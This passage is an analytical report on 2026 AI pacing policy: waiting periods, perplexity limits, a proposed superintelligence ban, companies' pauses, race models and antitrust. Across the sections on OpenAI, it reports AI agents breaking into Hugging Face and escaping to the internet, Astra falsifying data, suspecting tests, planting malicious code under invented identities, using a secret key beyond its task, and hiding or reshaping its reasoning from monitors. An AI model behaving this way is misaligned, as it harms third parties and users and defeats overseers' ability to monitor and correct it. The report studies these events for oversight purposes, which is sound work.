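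The table also overstates the slowdown because researchers can keep using older models during the wait. If the new model makes research 25% faster than the old one did, a 14-day wait loses only 2.8 days of progress. If it makes research three times as fast, the wait loses more than nine days. The wait therefore slows research most after a big jump in capability, when there is most reason to be careful.

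Fourteen days isn't long enough for a thorough outside investigation. METR's study took 78 days, so it would have fit within a 90-day wait but not a 60-day one. An embedded evaluator who already knew the company could work faster, but would still need time to run new tests and persuade someone to act on the results.

The rule also needs a clear starting point. A developer that trains a model continuously could argue about when training ended, and one that makes many small updates could claim that none of them advances the frontier. The law could treat a model as new once it beats the last model cleared for research by a set margin on agreed tests. The clock would start when the developer saved the version it planned to use. An inspector could then compare that time with the start of the first capabilities job in the company's logs. The exemption for safety research would be harder to police,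 because some tools, such as one that finds errors in a model's code, help with both safety and capabilities research.

### A limit on perplexity

A waiting period slows development but never stops it at a particular level. OpenAI's proposal would set a level at which development would stop, preferably measured by perplexity alongside other tests.

A language model reads text and gives each possible next word a probability. Perplexity is calculated from the probabilities it gave to the words that actually came next. Suppose the model gave the three words of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of that is 1/4, which is a kind of average probability for the right word. The perplexity is 1 divided by this average, or 4, meaning the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing evenly among four words. A model that predicted every word with certainty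 would have a perplexity of 1, so lower is better.

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published on 22 November 2026, makes the fullest case for using this as a limit. He reports the logarithm of perplexity on a sample of OpenAI's internal code, which was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since fallen below 0.8. Assuming these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the average probability a model assigned to the correct piece of text was 37% for GPT-3.5 and is 47% for a newer model that scores about 0.76.

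Pachocki argues that the most surprising new abilities come from pre-training, and that later training mostly brings them out. Researchers have tracked perplexity for many years, and it would still work as a measure if AI did most of the research, whereas ordinary tests become useless once models get nearly everything right. OpenAI's staff had been giving their models unsolved mathematics problems for more than a year when the model at about 0.76 on this measure suddenly began to produce groundbreaking results. He thinks something similar could happen in research on pre-training itself as soon as 2027, and that work on alignment and monitoring probably wouldn't keep up.

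Pachocki therefore wants developers to agree on a first limit and on what they must achieve before passing it, such as a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning. OpenAI also wants the first limit to focus on how well people can monitor a model. Pachocki expects more "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68, though he doesn't know what they will be. He hasn't proposed a number for the first limit or a date for adopting it, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out.

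A perplexity limit has one clear advantage over a cap on computing power. A more efficient way to pre-train models lets researchers build a more capable model within the computing cap, but the model's lower perplexity still brings them closer to the perplexity limit. A METR researcher who posts as Tenobrus makes roughly this point in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

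Pachocki admits that scores from different companies are hard to compare. Companies test on different data and split text into tokens of different sizes. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total error of 20 on the logarithmic scale. If one company splits the passage into 25 tokens and the other into 20, their scores will be 0.8 and 1.0. That difference is nearly as large as the one between GPT-3.5 and OpenAI's model at 0.76.

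Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggests dividing the error by the length of the text in bytes instead, which would remove this problem. The score of 0.819 he published for a Microsoft model is directly comparable with OpenAI's because Microsoft used the same tokens and had permission to use OpenAI's test data. Other companies would need a shared test set that none of them had trained on, so an independent body would probably have to keep it secret.

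More seriously, perplexity doesn't reflect much of what developers do after pre-training. Pachocki acknowledges that letting a model reason step by step greatly increases its abilities without lowering its perplexity. thezvi notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have nearly the same perplexity, while GPT-4.5 did noticeably better than either because it was larger. A limit set just beyond GPT-4's score would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed GPT-5.2, a much stronger model for most purposes. Developers under such a limit would also put more effort into methods that improve a model without lowering its perplexity.

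The meaning of a given score is also unclear. Many things improved at OpenAI while perplexity was falling, so the fall may not have caused the jump in mathematics at 0.76. Some text is impossible to predict, so the score has a minimum, but nobody knows what it is. If it is 0.6, moving from 0.8 to 0.7 removes half of the avoidable error, but if it is 0.3, the same move removes only a fifth. Pachocki expects small gains near the minimum to bring larger leaps in intelligence, so the steps between limits would have to shrink, but nobody knows by how much.

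Perplexity also doesn't show how a model compares with people, which is what OpenAI's principle is about. Redwood Research found in 2022 that people were worse at predicting the next token than even fairly small language models, so by that measure AI passed human ability years ago. Developers could therefore use perplexity as a signal to stop and run other tests, but it can't show how far superintelligence should exceed people, or whether it already does.

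### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The bill that Sanders and Casar introduced on 23 September 2026 would permanently ban building or deploying artificial superintelligence in the United States, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The ban would cover any system that outperformed people in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment.

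The bill would also immediately pause work on "advanced" AI, which its official summary defines as systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. That is roughly the scale of GPT-4, so the pause would affect every frontier developer. It would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, developers and sellers of such systems would need a federal charter. Regulators would also watch for systems that can modify themselves, which the summary treats as a sign of danger. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

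The pause has no end date. Congress could prolong the pause for years by refusing to fund the department, whether or not anyone was making progress on safety. A president who wanted the pause to end could fill the posts quickly and approve lenient rules. Requiring specific evidence of safety before the pause ended would tie it more closely to its purpose.

Prison is a stronger deterrent than the fines in state laws, because an executive can't pass a prison sentence on to the shareholders. But it also requires a much clearer rule, because American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids. The 10²⁵ line should pass that test easily, since a developer can count operations, but the definition of superintelligence may not.

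### Testing for superintelligence before anyone builds it

To apply the first definition, someone has to decide which people the system must beat, at which tasks and by how much. Suppose a model beats the average adult at 80 of 100 tasks but beats specialists at only 30. It is superintelligent by the first standard but not the second, and a different list of tasks could reverse either result. Amodei writes that AI is surpassing human abilities "in domain after domain", so a ban with a low standard might cover models that companies already sell.

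A regulator could fix much of this by publishing a list of occupations, comparing the model with qualified professionals in each, and limiting the number of occupations in which the model may outperform them. Two inspectors could then agree on the result for a finished model. But the bill bans building a system that exceeds the limit, so a developer needs to know whether a model will exceed it before the model is finished and can be tested.

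Forecasting what a model will be able to do is much harder than forecasting how well it will predict text. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately forecast how well GPT-4 would predict text, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. But OpenAI acknowledged in its essay that it was "not at all clear" beforehand which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. In a reply that thezvi quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, wrote that nobody on Earth had predicted it.

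Another approach is to test the model during training. A developer running a 10²⁷-operation job could stop to test at 1, 2, 4 and 8 × 10²⁶ operations. Each test would need its own round of reinforcement learning, because a half-trained model may not show abilities that later training would bring out. This would be slow and expensive, and a dangerous ability could still appear between two tests. Models may also recognise a test and hide what they can do, a problem that Pachocki expects to get worse.

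The second definition is even harder to test, since no one can safely let a system try to disempower humanity. Testers can only check for abilities the system would need, such as hacking into well-defended networks or copying itself to other computers. Whether those abilities would be enough also depends on things outside the model, including how many copies are running and how well people have protected their systems. The same model could meet the definition one year and fail it the next because defences had improved.

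A regulator would therefore have to stop development some way short of superintelligence, based on things it can measure. The bill's pause uses computing power as the measure. The new department could also limit how much each model improves on the last, for example by requiring that its log-perplexity be no more than 0.02 below that of the last model that passed the department's tests. Developers would then learn about each model before building a slightly better one. But the sudden results in mathematics suggest that a small drop in perplexity may bring a large gain in ability, so even this rule would need a generous margin.

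## Have developers kept to their limits when it was costly?

No developer has yet reached a legal ceiling on capability, so nobody knows how one would behave there. But in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both faced self-imposed limits that were expensive to keep. They kept some and dropped one. People still disagree about whether OpenAI kept another, because its wording is so loose.

### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

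In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to stop training more capable models whenever its safeguards did not keep up with their capabilities. It never announced a pause under that promise. By early 2026 a pause seemed more likely, because the company was struggling to show that Claude Opus 4.6 was still below its threshold for AI research. On 24 February, a new version of the policy took effect that no longer included the promise.

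Anthropic argued that if careful developers stop while careless ones carry on, the careless ones set the pace and the world becomes less safe. It added that the security it had once planned to require for future models was probably beyond any single company, and that governments had done less than it had hoped. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping alone wouldn't have helped anyone. In the same article, Chris Painter, METR's policy director, worried about "frog-boiling", where without fixed lines, danger could build up gradually with no single moment that raises alarm.

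Kaplan may well be right about what a lone pause would achieve. But Anthropic already had plenty of rivals when it made the promise in 2023. By 2026, keeping it would have meant giving up far more, and the point of a promise is to bind you when that happens.

### Two restrictions the Pentagon wanted removed

In the same week, Anthropic held to two other limits under heavy pressure. It had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), and wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Amodei refused, and Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products. In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic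 a supply-chain risk under two separate laws, which let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it.

Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. On 27 August, a federal court in California struck down one of the designations. The law behind that designation concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a military system, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains, and Anthropic is not an adversary. The court also found that the government had unconstitutionally punished the company for speaking out, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

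On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two to one. The second law covers risks from "any person", and the majority held that it doesn't require bad intent. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the evidence that persuaded the majority. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. Officials feared that people would die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the second law also required malice.

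Anthropic has challenged the ruling, but the designation still stood in mid-November. Contractors don't have to remove Claude until a Pentagon contracting officer orders it in writing. The California court's order still blocks the broader designation.

The majority's reasoning could discourage other developers from setting limits. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with the military version of Claude after delivery, but they thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. On that view, training a model to refuse certain tasks can make its developer a security risk, even if the developer announces the refusals and means no harm.

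This is the best-documented case of a developer being penalized for keeping a limit, because the government imposed the penalty and judges examined the facts. The Washington majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. Anthropic warned in court filings that it could lose billions of dollars in revenue. It also gained from the dispute, since Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store that weekend. In November, the company reached a market value of $2 trillion on its first day of trading, so investors evidently didn't expect the designation to cripple it.

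Anthropic gave up one limit and kept two others within days, probably in large part because it had less to lose by keeping those two. Losing the Pentagon meant losing one large customer and perhaps some contractors, whereas with a long pause in training Anthropic could have lost its place among the leaders. The military restrictions were also specific enough that everyone would have noticed if it had given in. But they limit how customers use a model, so keeping them is weak evidence of whether Anthropic would stop building one.

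### OpenAI stops training in August

OpenAI had a relevant limit in force when its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before a High model is released, and during development as well if the model is Critical. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the restraint that followed to the break-in and to early evidence that Astra might be Critical.

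OpenAI's first step, straight after the break-in and before it had said that Astra might be Critical, was to halt the use of frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or reach the internet through tools. Engineers soon restored a more restricted way of running code, then reviewed the other jobs one by one to decide which could resume. The two-week pause in reinforcement learning was in addition to this halt. When the company described these measures on 18 August, many jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems, and safety research had priority.

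OpenAI says the work caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no total. The pause may have cost less than this suggests, because chips that aren't doing reinforcement learning can do other work, such as pre-training or serving customers. OpenAI hasn't said how many chips were idle.

OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August. It had used smaller runs to see how its models behaved and to test its safeguards, and had set new requirements for the training environment. It named no outside body that had approved the restart. On 20 September, a research model used a configuration error to get onto the internet. The new requirements were supposed to prevent a single breach from giving a model internet access, so either they hadn't been applied to every system or they didn't work as intended.

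### Did OpenAI release Astra without knowing whether it was safe?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. In a podcast episode for 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, Rodriguez (2026) claims that testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether the model was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway. The charge is serious because OpenAI's own rules require it to minimise the risk before release.

The claim seems to come from the work of Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Apollo had three days to test a nearly final version of Astra and could see its written reasoning. In a simulated research job, Astra falsified data in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra's reasoning showed that it suspected a test in 41% of samples, and in 51% at its highest reasoning setting. Apollo concluded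 that because it had so little time and Astra so often suspected a test, the low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

Rodriguez is roughly right about Apollo, but she makes the finding sound broader than it was. Apollo was judging only its own tests of deception and sabotage, not everything that could make Astra dangerous, such as whether criminals could get past its refusals.

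The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had more definite findings, some of them worse. It gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated setting where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra sometimes attacked unrelated open-source software projects. It invented identities to deceive their developers and made useful contributions to earn their trust before submitting malicious code. This happened in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. AISI found no sabotage of safety research.

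AISI published its own account on 28 September. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards off, a pre-release version of Astra completed a simulated supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of that gap may reflect skill, since a more skilled model completes more of the attacks it starts. The gap still fits poorly with OpenAI's claim that Astra is better aligned than Sol.

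OpenAI's main evidence for that claim came from its own tests. It replayed 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to coding agents, and its monitor flagged 34 cases of serious misbehaviour by Astra (about 630 per million tasks) and 73 by Sol. In one case, the user had only asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice, but it took a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages on Slack. OpenAI also built a trap modelled on the Hugging Face break-in. Sol took the bait in 56% of runs and Astra never did. That result is less reassuring because AISI's test, which was also based on real attacks, caught Astra dozens of times.

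OpenAI admits that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. When researchers told the models to control the style or content of their written reasoning, Astra succeeded in 61% of moderate-length cases and Sol in 16%. In one evaluation, just learning that a monitor would read its reasoning could lead Astra to write much less of it. OpenAI says it won't accept a further decline in monitorability beyond "a limit" without new ways to show that a model is aligned, but it hasn't said what the limit is.

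The critique *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* argues that better scores on everyday tasks don't establish better alignment, and makes the same complaint about Anthropic. OpenAI partly conceded the point six days after the release, when it added a note that a lack of observed failures doesn't show that a model is reliable in other settings.

OpenAI probably didn't break its limit as written. Its framework calls for safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI judged that Astra's did, partly because monitoring would stop many unauthorised actions. Apollo's doubts couldn't block the release because the framework didn't require an outside tester to agree. If the framework had put the burden of proof on the developer, three days of inconclusive testing would have counted against releasing the model.

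### Eleven days in September

After the 20 September escape, OpenAI paused training and tool use for its most capable models. Its framework hadn't named such an event as a trigger, so the pause was a reaction to an accident. OpenAI later said the pause came "at a real competitive cost" but again gave no figure.

The evidence for restarting was better this time. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that agents escaped their isolated environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet, partly through previously unknown software flaws. One was in Brotli, a compression tool that many websites rely on. OpenAI fixed what the agents had found, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, barred internet access and resumed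 training on 1 October.

OpenAI says it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That does not rule out more difficult routes, and Astra had just shown how persistent a model can be with difficult problems. OpenAI also chose the test, ran it and decided when it had passed.

Outsiders learned of the restart only on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had described several weaknesses they found in OpenAI's internal systems during a trial review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

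In late September, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model hadn't reliably stayed within the scope of what users had authorised in internal tests. This is the clearest case of OpenAI giving up a product because of test results, and no break-in by that model had forced the decision. OpenAI mentioned the decision in a single line in November and gave no results, so outsiders can't compare GPT-6.1 with the Astra model that customers already use. The older model's release is harder to defend if GPT-6.1 behaved no worse, while shelving GPT-6.1 was an easier decision than it appears if it behaved much worse.

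### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic raised the standard it wanted to meet before training its next model, and moved the start of pre-training from November to January. Amodei says that neither an incident nor a credible suspicion of one prompted the delay. The company's policy didn't require it either, since the duty to delay now applies only in unusual conditions. Anthropic also put off full internal use of one frontier model and paused general releases of new ones.

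Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* describes how the company is using the delay. Dozens of technical staff had already moved to safety and security, mostly from the teams that train and run the models, and more than 100 others are following, including some senior team leaders. Anthropic has built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and is replacing outside software with its own. It has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, though that number is hard to interpret without knowing how many were serious.

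Amodei calls a six-week delay substantial because only a few months often separate the leading American companies, while Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind. On those figures, the delay would use up about half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China. The actual loss should be smaller because progress hasn't stopped completely, and researchers can keep improving methods and existing models while they wait.

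The hold on releases is also narrower than it sounds. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* notes that Anthropic had kept releasing models in recent months, including updates to Mythos and Fable, its most advanced lines. Amodei says the setbacks have caused "costly delays". Their cost will depend largely on how long the hold lasts, and he hasn't given an end date.

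Anthropic has not published its test for starting pre-training. It says it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied in January. METR's evaluators have been working with the company since October and may be able to say whether Anthropic's judgement was reasonable, but they cannot prevent pre-training from starting.

### How developers treat cheaper promises

These few cases come from two companies in one year. Researchers have checked a wider range of promises, but most of those required developers to give up much less.

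*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored 16 companies that had signed eight commitments in 2023 and 2024. It broke each commitment into specific actions and gave credit for those the company had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. Companies did worst on protecting their models' weights from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. A company that protects its weights but doesn't disclose how gets the same score as one that does nothing, so the low average probably exaggerates the neglect.

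In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling and colleagues scored 12 safety frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Hardly any framework set a numerical limit on acceptable risk or a capability threshold at which development would pause.

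The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, asks a panel of experts to grade companies on their policies and conduct combined. In its *AI Safety Index* of December 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five companies got a D or slightly lower. No company got higher than a D for its plans to keep control of superintelligence. The institute wants superintelligence prohibited, so it isn't neutral, but its results broadly match those of Stelling and colleagues.

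All three studies came out before the pauses of 2026. A high grade doesn't predict what a company will do under pressure. Anthropic ranked at or near the top in both gradings of frameworks shortly before it withdrew its promise to pause.

Individual breaches may reveal more. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, companies promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. xAI had only a draft by then, set itself a May deadline for the final version, and missed that too. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, several weeks before it published the model's safety documentation. Neither promise would have cost much to keep. If companies miss deadlines for safety documents when they are in a hurry, it's hard to be confident that they would stop a training run worth billions unless forced to.

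In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the protections against misbehaviour that its framework required for a model rated High in hacking. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also act on their own for long periods, and admitted that the wording was ambiguous. California's SB 53 obliges companies to follow their published frameworks, so the meaning of the requirement could decide whether OpenAI broke the law. The dispute also shows how a company can keep to a limit by deciding afterwards what the limit meant.

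### Are the pauses sincere?

Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* asked in September whether the industry's call to slow down was "a safety pause or a strategic retreat". Anthropic and OpenAI were competing for market dominance ahead of share listings that could raise tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, and commercial rivals rarely hold back when so much money is at stake. Sceptics can also point to self-interested reasons for restraint. A company that has just broken into somebody else's network has to stop and fix the fault, whatever it thinks about superintelligence, because the next victim might sue. Announcing that a model is too dangerous to release also advertises how powerful it is. And a company that is ahead, as Karpf said of Anthropic, has good reason to want a slower race.

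| Restraint | Did a published rule require it? | What ended it, or would | Where most of the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms | No, but it had stated both restrictions | Still in force | Court rulings |
| OpenAI's August pause | Partly | New security requirements of its own | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's September pause | No | Its agents' attempts to escape, then repairs | OpenAI, with some findings by METR and Redwood |
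| OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Not clear | Not stated | A press report and one line from OpenAI |
| Anthropic's delay of pre-training | No | Its own satisfaction in January | Anthropic |

The table partly supports the sceptic. A published threshold required at most one of the pauses in training, and even that one began with an accident. Companies also choose which pauses to announce. If a company quietly exceeded a private limit this year, the breach wouldn't appear in any list like this.

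But the view that it was all for show doesn't fit the details well. OpenAI halted its riskiest research jobs weeks before it explained the measures in public, which would be a poor way to get publicity. Moving more than 100 people out of other work, or using a fifth more computing power on the jobs a company monitors, would also be a lot to do just for press coverage. Anthropic revealed its delay 11 days after listing its shares, and the price had fallen below the offer price the week before, so it was a bad time to tell investors that the next model would be late. The shares were up about 8% on the morning of the announcement, The Straits Times reported, but one morning's trading can't show whether investors liked the delay or were reacting to something else.

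A developer's restraint may be both sincere and self-interested. Amodei claims that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or a good part of its lead for its mission. In the same essay, he explains that responsible practices attract recruits and sometimes customers, and that rivals copy these practices to avoid losing recruits and customers themselves. If he's right, the benefits of restraint partly offset what a company gives up. That makes modest pauses more believable, because a company could sincerely commit to them without losing too much. It gives less reason to expect very long pauses, since goodwill among recruits wouldn't make up for losing the race.

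It's also impossible to say how much safer these delays have made anyone, because nobody knows what Anthropic's next model would have done if training had begun in November, or whether OpenAI would have found the flaws in its systems without stopping. The firmest evidence is about how long the delays were. OpenAI paused training for about two weeks each time and delayed its largest run somewhat longer, while Anthropic has planned a delay of at least six weeks. No frontier developer has yet delayed long enough to lose its place to a competitor.

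Anthropic's own case would be more informative if, before January, the company published its conditions for starting pre-training and METR then reported whether it had met them. A further delay would then show that Anthropic had put a safety test ahead of its schedule. If pre-training starts on time and Anthropic doesn't say what it checked, outsiders won't be able to tell whether the company met a standard or just kept to a date it had already picked.

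## Can a limit hold if rivals do not accept it, and who would check?

The pauses of 2026 were too short for any company to fall behind its rivals. One objection to longer pauses is that a careful developer who slows down lets a careless one take the lead. The competitor clauses in company frameworks are based on the same concern.

An invented example shows when the objection is right. Two companies have an equal chance of building superintelligence first. The risk of catastrophe is 5% if the careful one finishes first and 30% if the careless one does, so the overall risk is 17.5%. The careful company then slows down, which cuts its own risk to 2% but lowers its chance of finishing first to 20%. The overall risk rises to 24.4%, because the careless company now usually wins. Slowing down would have made the world safer only if the careful company had kept at least about a 45% chance of winning.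 The objection is therefore stronger the more a limit reduces a careful company's chance of finishing first.

### Racing to the precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled how far competing teams would cut their precautions. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and μ. It then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards its rivals. When e is 1, losing to a rival is as bad for a team as a disaster.

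μ determines how much skill matters compared with recklessness. When μ is 2, the skill gap between the best and worst teams can be twice the advantage a team gains by dropping every precaution.

Suppose no team knows its own capability or any other team's. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But with n teams, it would have won one race in n anyway, and in those races the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which happens when their safety level s equals μ/(en). Adding teams makes the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to win anyway, so it has less to lose by cutting safety.

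Now suppose everyone can see that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ (delta). If the leader's safety is s, the runner-up must cut its own to s − Δ to draw level. Winning would then be worth s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win would be worth s(1 − e). The runner-up has no reason to try if the leader's safety is Δ/e or lower, so the leader cuts its precautions to that level. When e is 1 and the lead is 0.1, the leader's safety is 0.1 and the risk of disaster is 90%.

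The table shows the risk of disaster from these formulas when μ is 2 and e is 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Ignorance is safer because a team that can't tell whether the race is close may be taking a risk for nothing. Reducing enmity (e) from 1 to 0.5 also lowers the risk with five fully informed teams from 67% to 45%.

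Adding teams can occasionally reduce the risk. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the most risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. If μ is 10, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%.

In the model, one careful team can also do little to reduce the overall risk. If one of the five teams that know nobody's capability adopts full precautions while the others stay at their usual level of 0.4, its chance of winning falls from 20% to about 3%, but the overall risk falls only from 60% to 58%.

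However, the model assumes a single race with one winner, in which every team understands the danger and none can make agreements. Real developers release one system after another, so they can see what their rivals do and respond. They also disagree about the danger, which could make the race riskier than the model predicts, since a team that underestimates the risk will take fewer precautions.

### What a careful developer can do alone

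A large lead leaves room for caution. In the version of the model where everyone's capability is public, a leader ahead by e or more can take full precautions and still win. Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are closer to one another than to their Chinese rivals, so they would have much more room for caution if they all slowed down together than if one slowed down alone.

Some limits also slow developers very little. Buying books instead of pirating them, or testing models on sealed networks, would hardly change who finishes first. Armstrong and colleagues suggest steering research towards technical approaches where taking risks gives a team very little advantage.

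Competition for recruits and customers can also help, and Amodei credits it with spreading good practice. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few do, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

There is some evidence for this. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026) reports that on the day Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators, Altman wrote that OpenAI would do the same. But the practices most likely to spread this way are ones that recruits can see and rivals can afford. A year-long pause would be visible but very expensive, and recruits who want to work on the best models might well prefer a company that kept going. Amodei also admits that his method works best for a company in the lead,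 and that leading speeds up the whole field.

### Agreements between companies

In July 2026, senior employees of several leading developers signed the Pacing the Frontier letter. They acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and called on the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). Amodei published his first essay on 12 September, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with it that day.

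Six days later, four paying users of the companies' chatbots sued. They claim the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make the users' subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress for regulation. The public posts are weak evidence of a deal, since agreeing with an essay doesn't commit anyone to a particular pace.

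An actual agreement between rival companies to slow down would be legally risky. The Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that a court could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement to limit output. Courts condemn the clearest agreements of that kind without considering their benefits. Companies would be safer if they funded safety research together and each set its own schedule. Good intentions may not help, since in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings.

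Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations, while Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for one. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October, AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

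Antitrust officials are also sceptical of an exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, as saying that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law leaves enough room for cooperation on safety and offered to meet any company with concerns. He pointed to a 2014 government statement that reassured companies they could share technical information about cyberattacks.

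A similar statement for AI would let companies warn each other about a new way to get past safeguards, but it might not cover an agreement about when to train or release models. It also wouldn't stop customers from suing, because official guidance mainly covers what the agencies will prosecute.

A law that set the same limit for every frontier developer would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because each company would be obeying the government and would not need a deal with its rivals. The law would also bind companies that refused to cooperate. Antitrust concerns are therefore a reason to prefer legislation to private agreements, but only a weak reason to give up on a common limit.

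### The White House Accord

The nearest thing to a common American standard is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* sets out its four layers:

- technical controls on each model during training and use, including controls to stop it from hacking into systems
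- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives both sets of findings and makes sure the company fixes any problems

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the Accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Accord could improve how companies carry out their own policies, and a board that has received a written warning can't easily claim ignorance later. But it doesn't limit how fast or how far a company may go, so a signatory could pass every audit while racing. It also doesn't name a common auditor or a single testing method, and it leaves the companies to work out standards at regular meetings.

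### The United States and China

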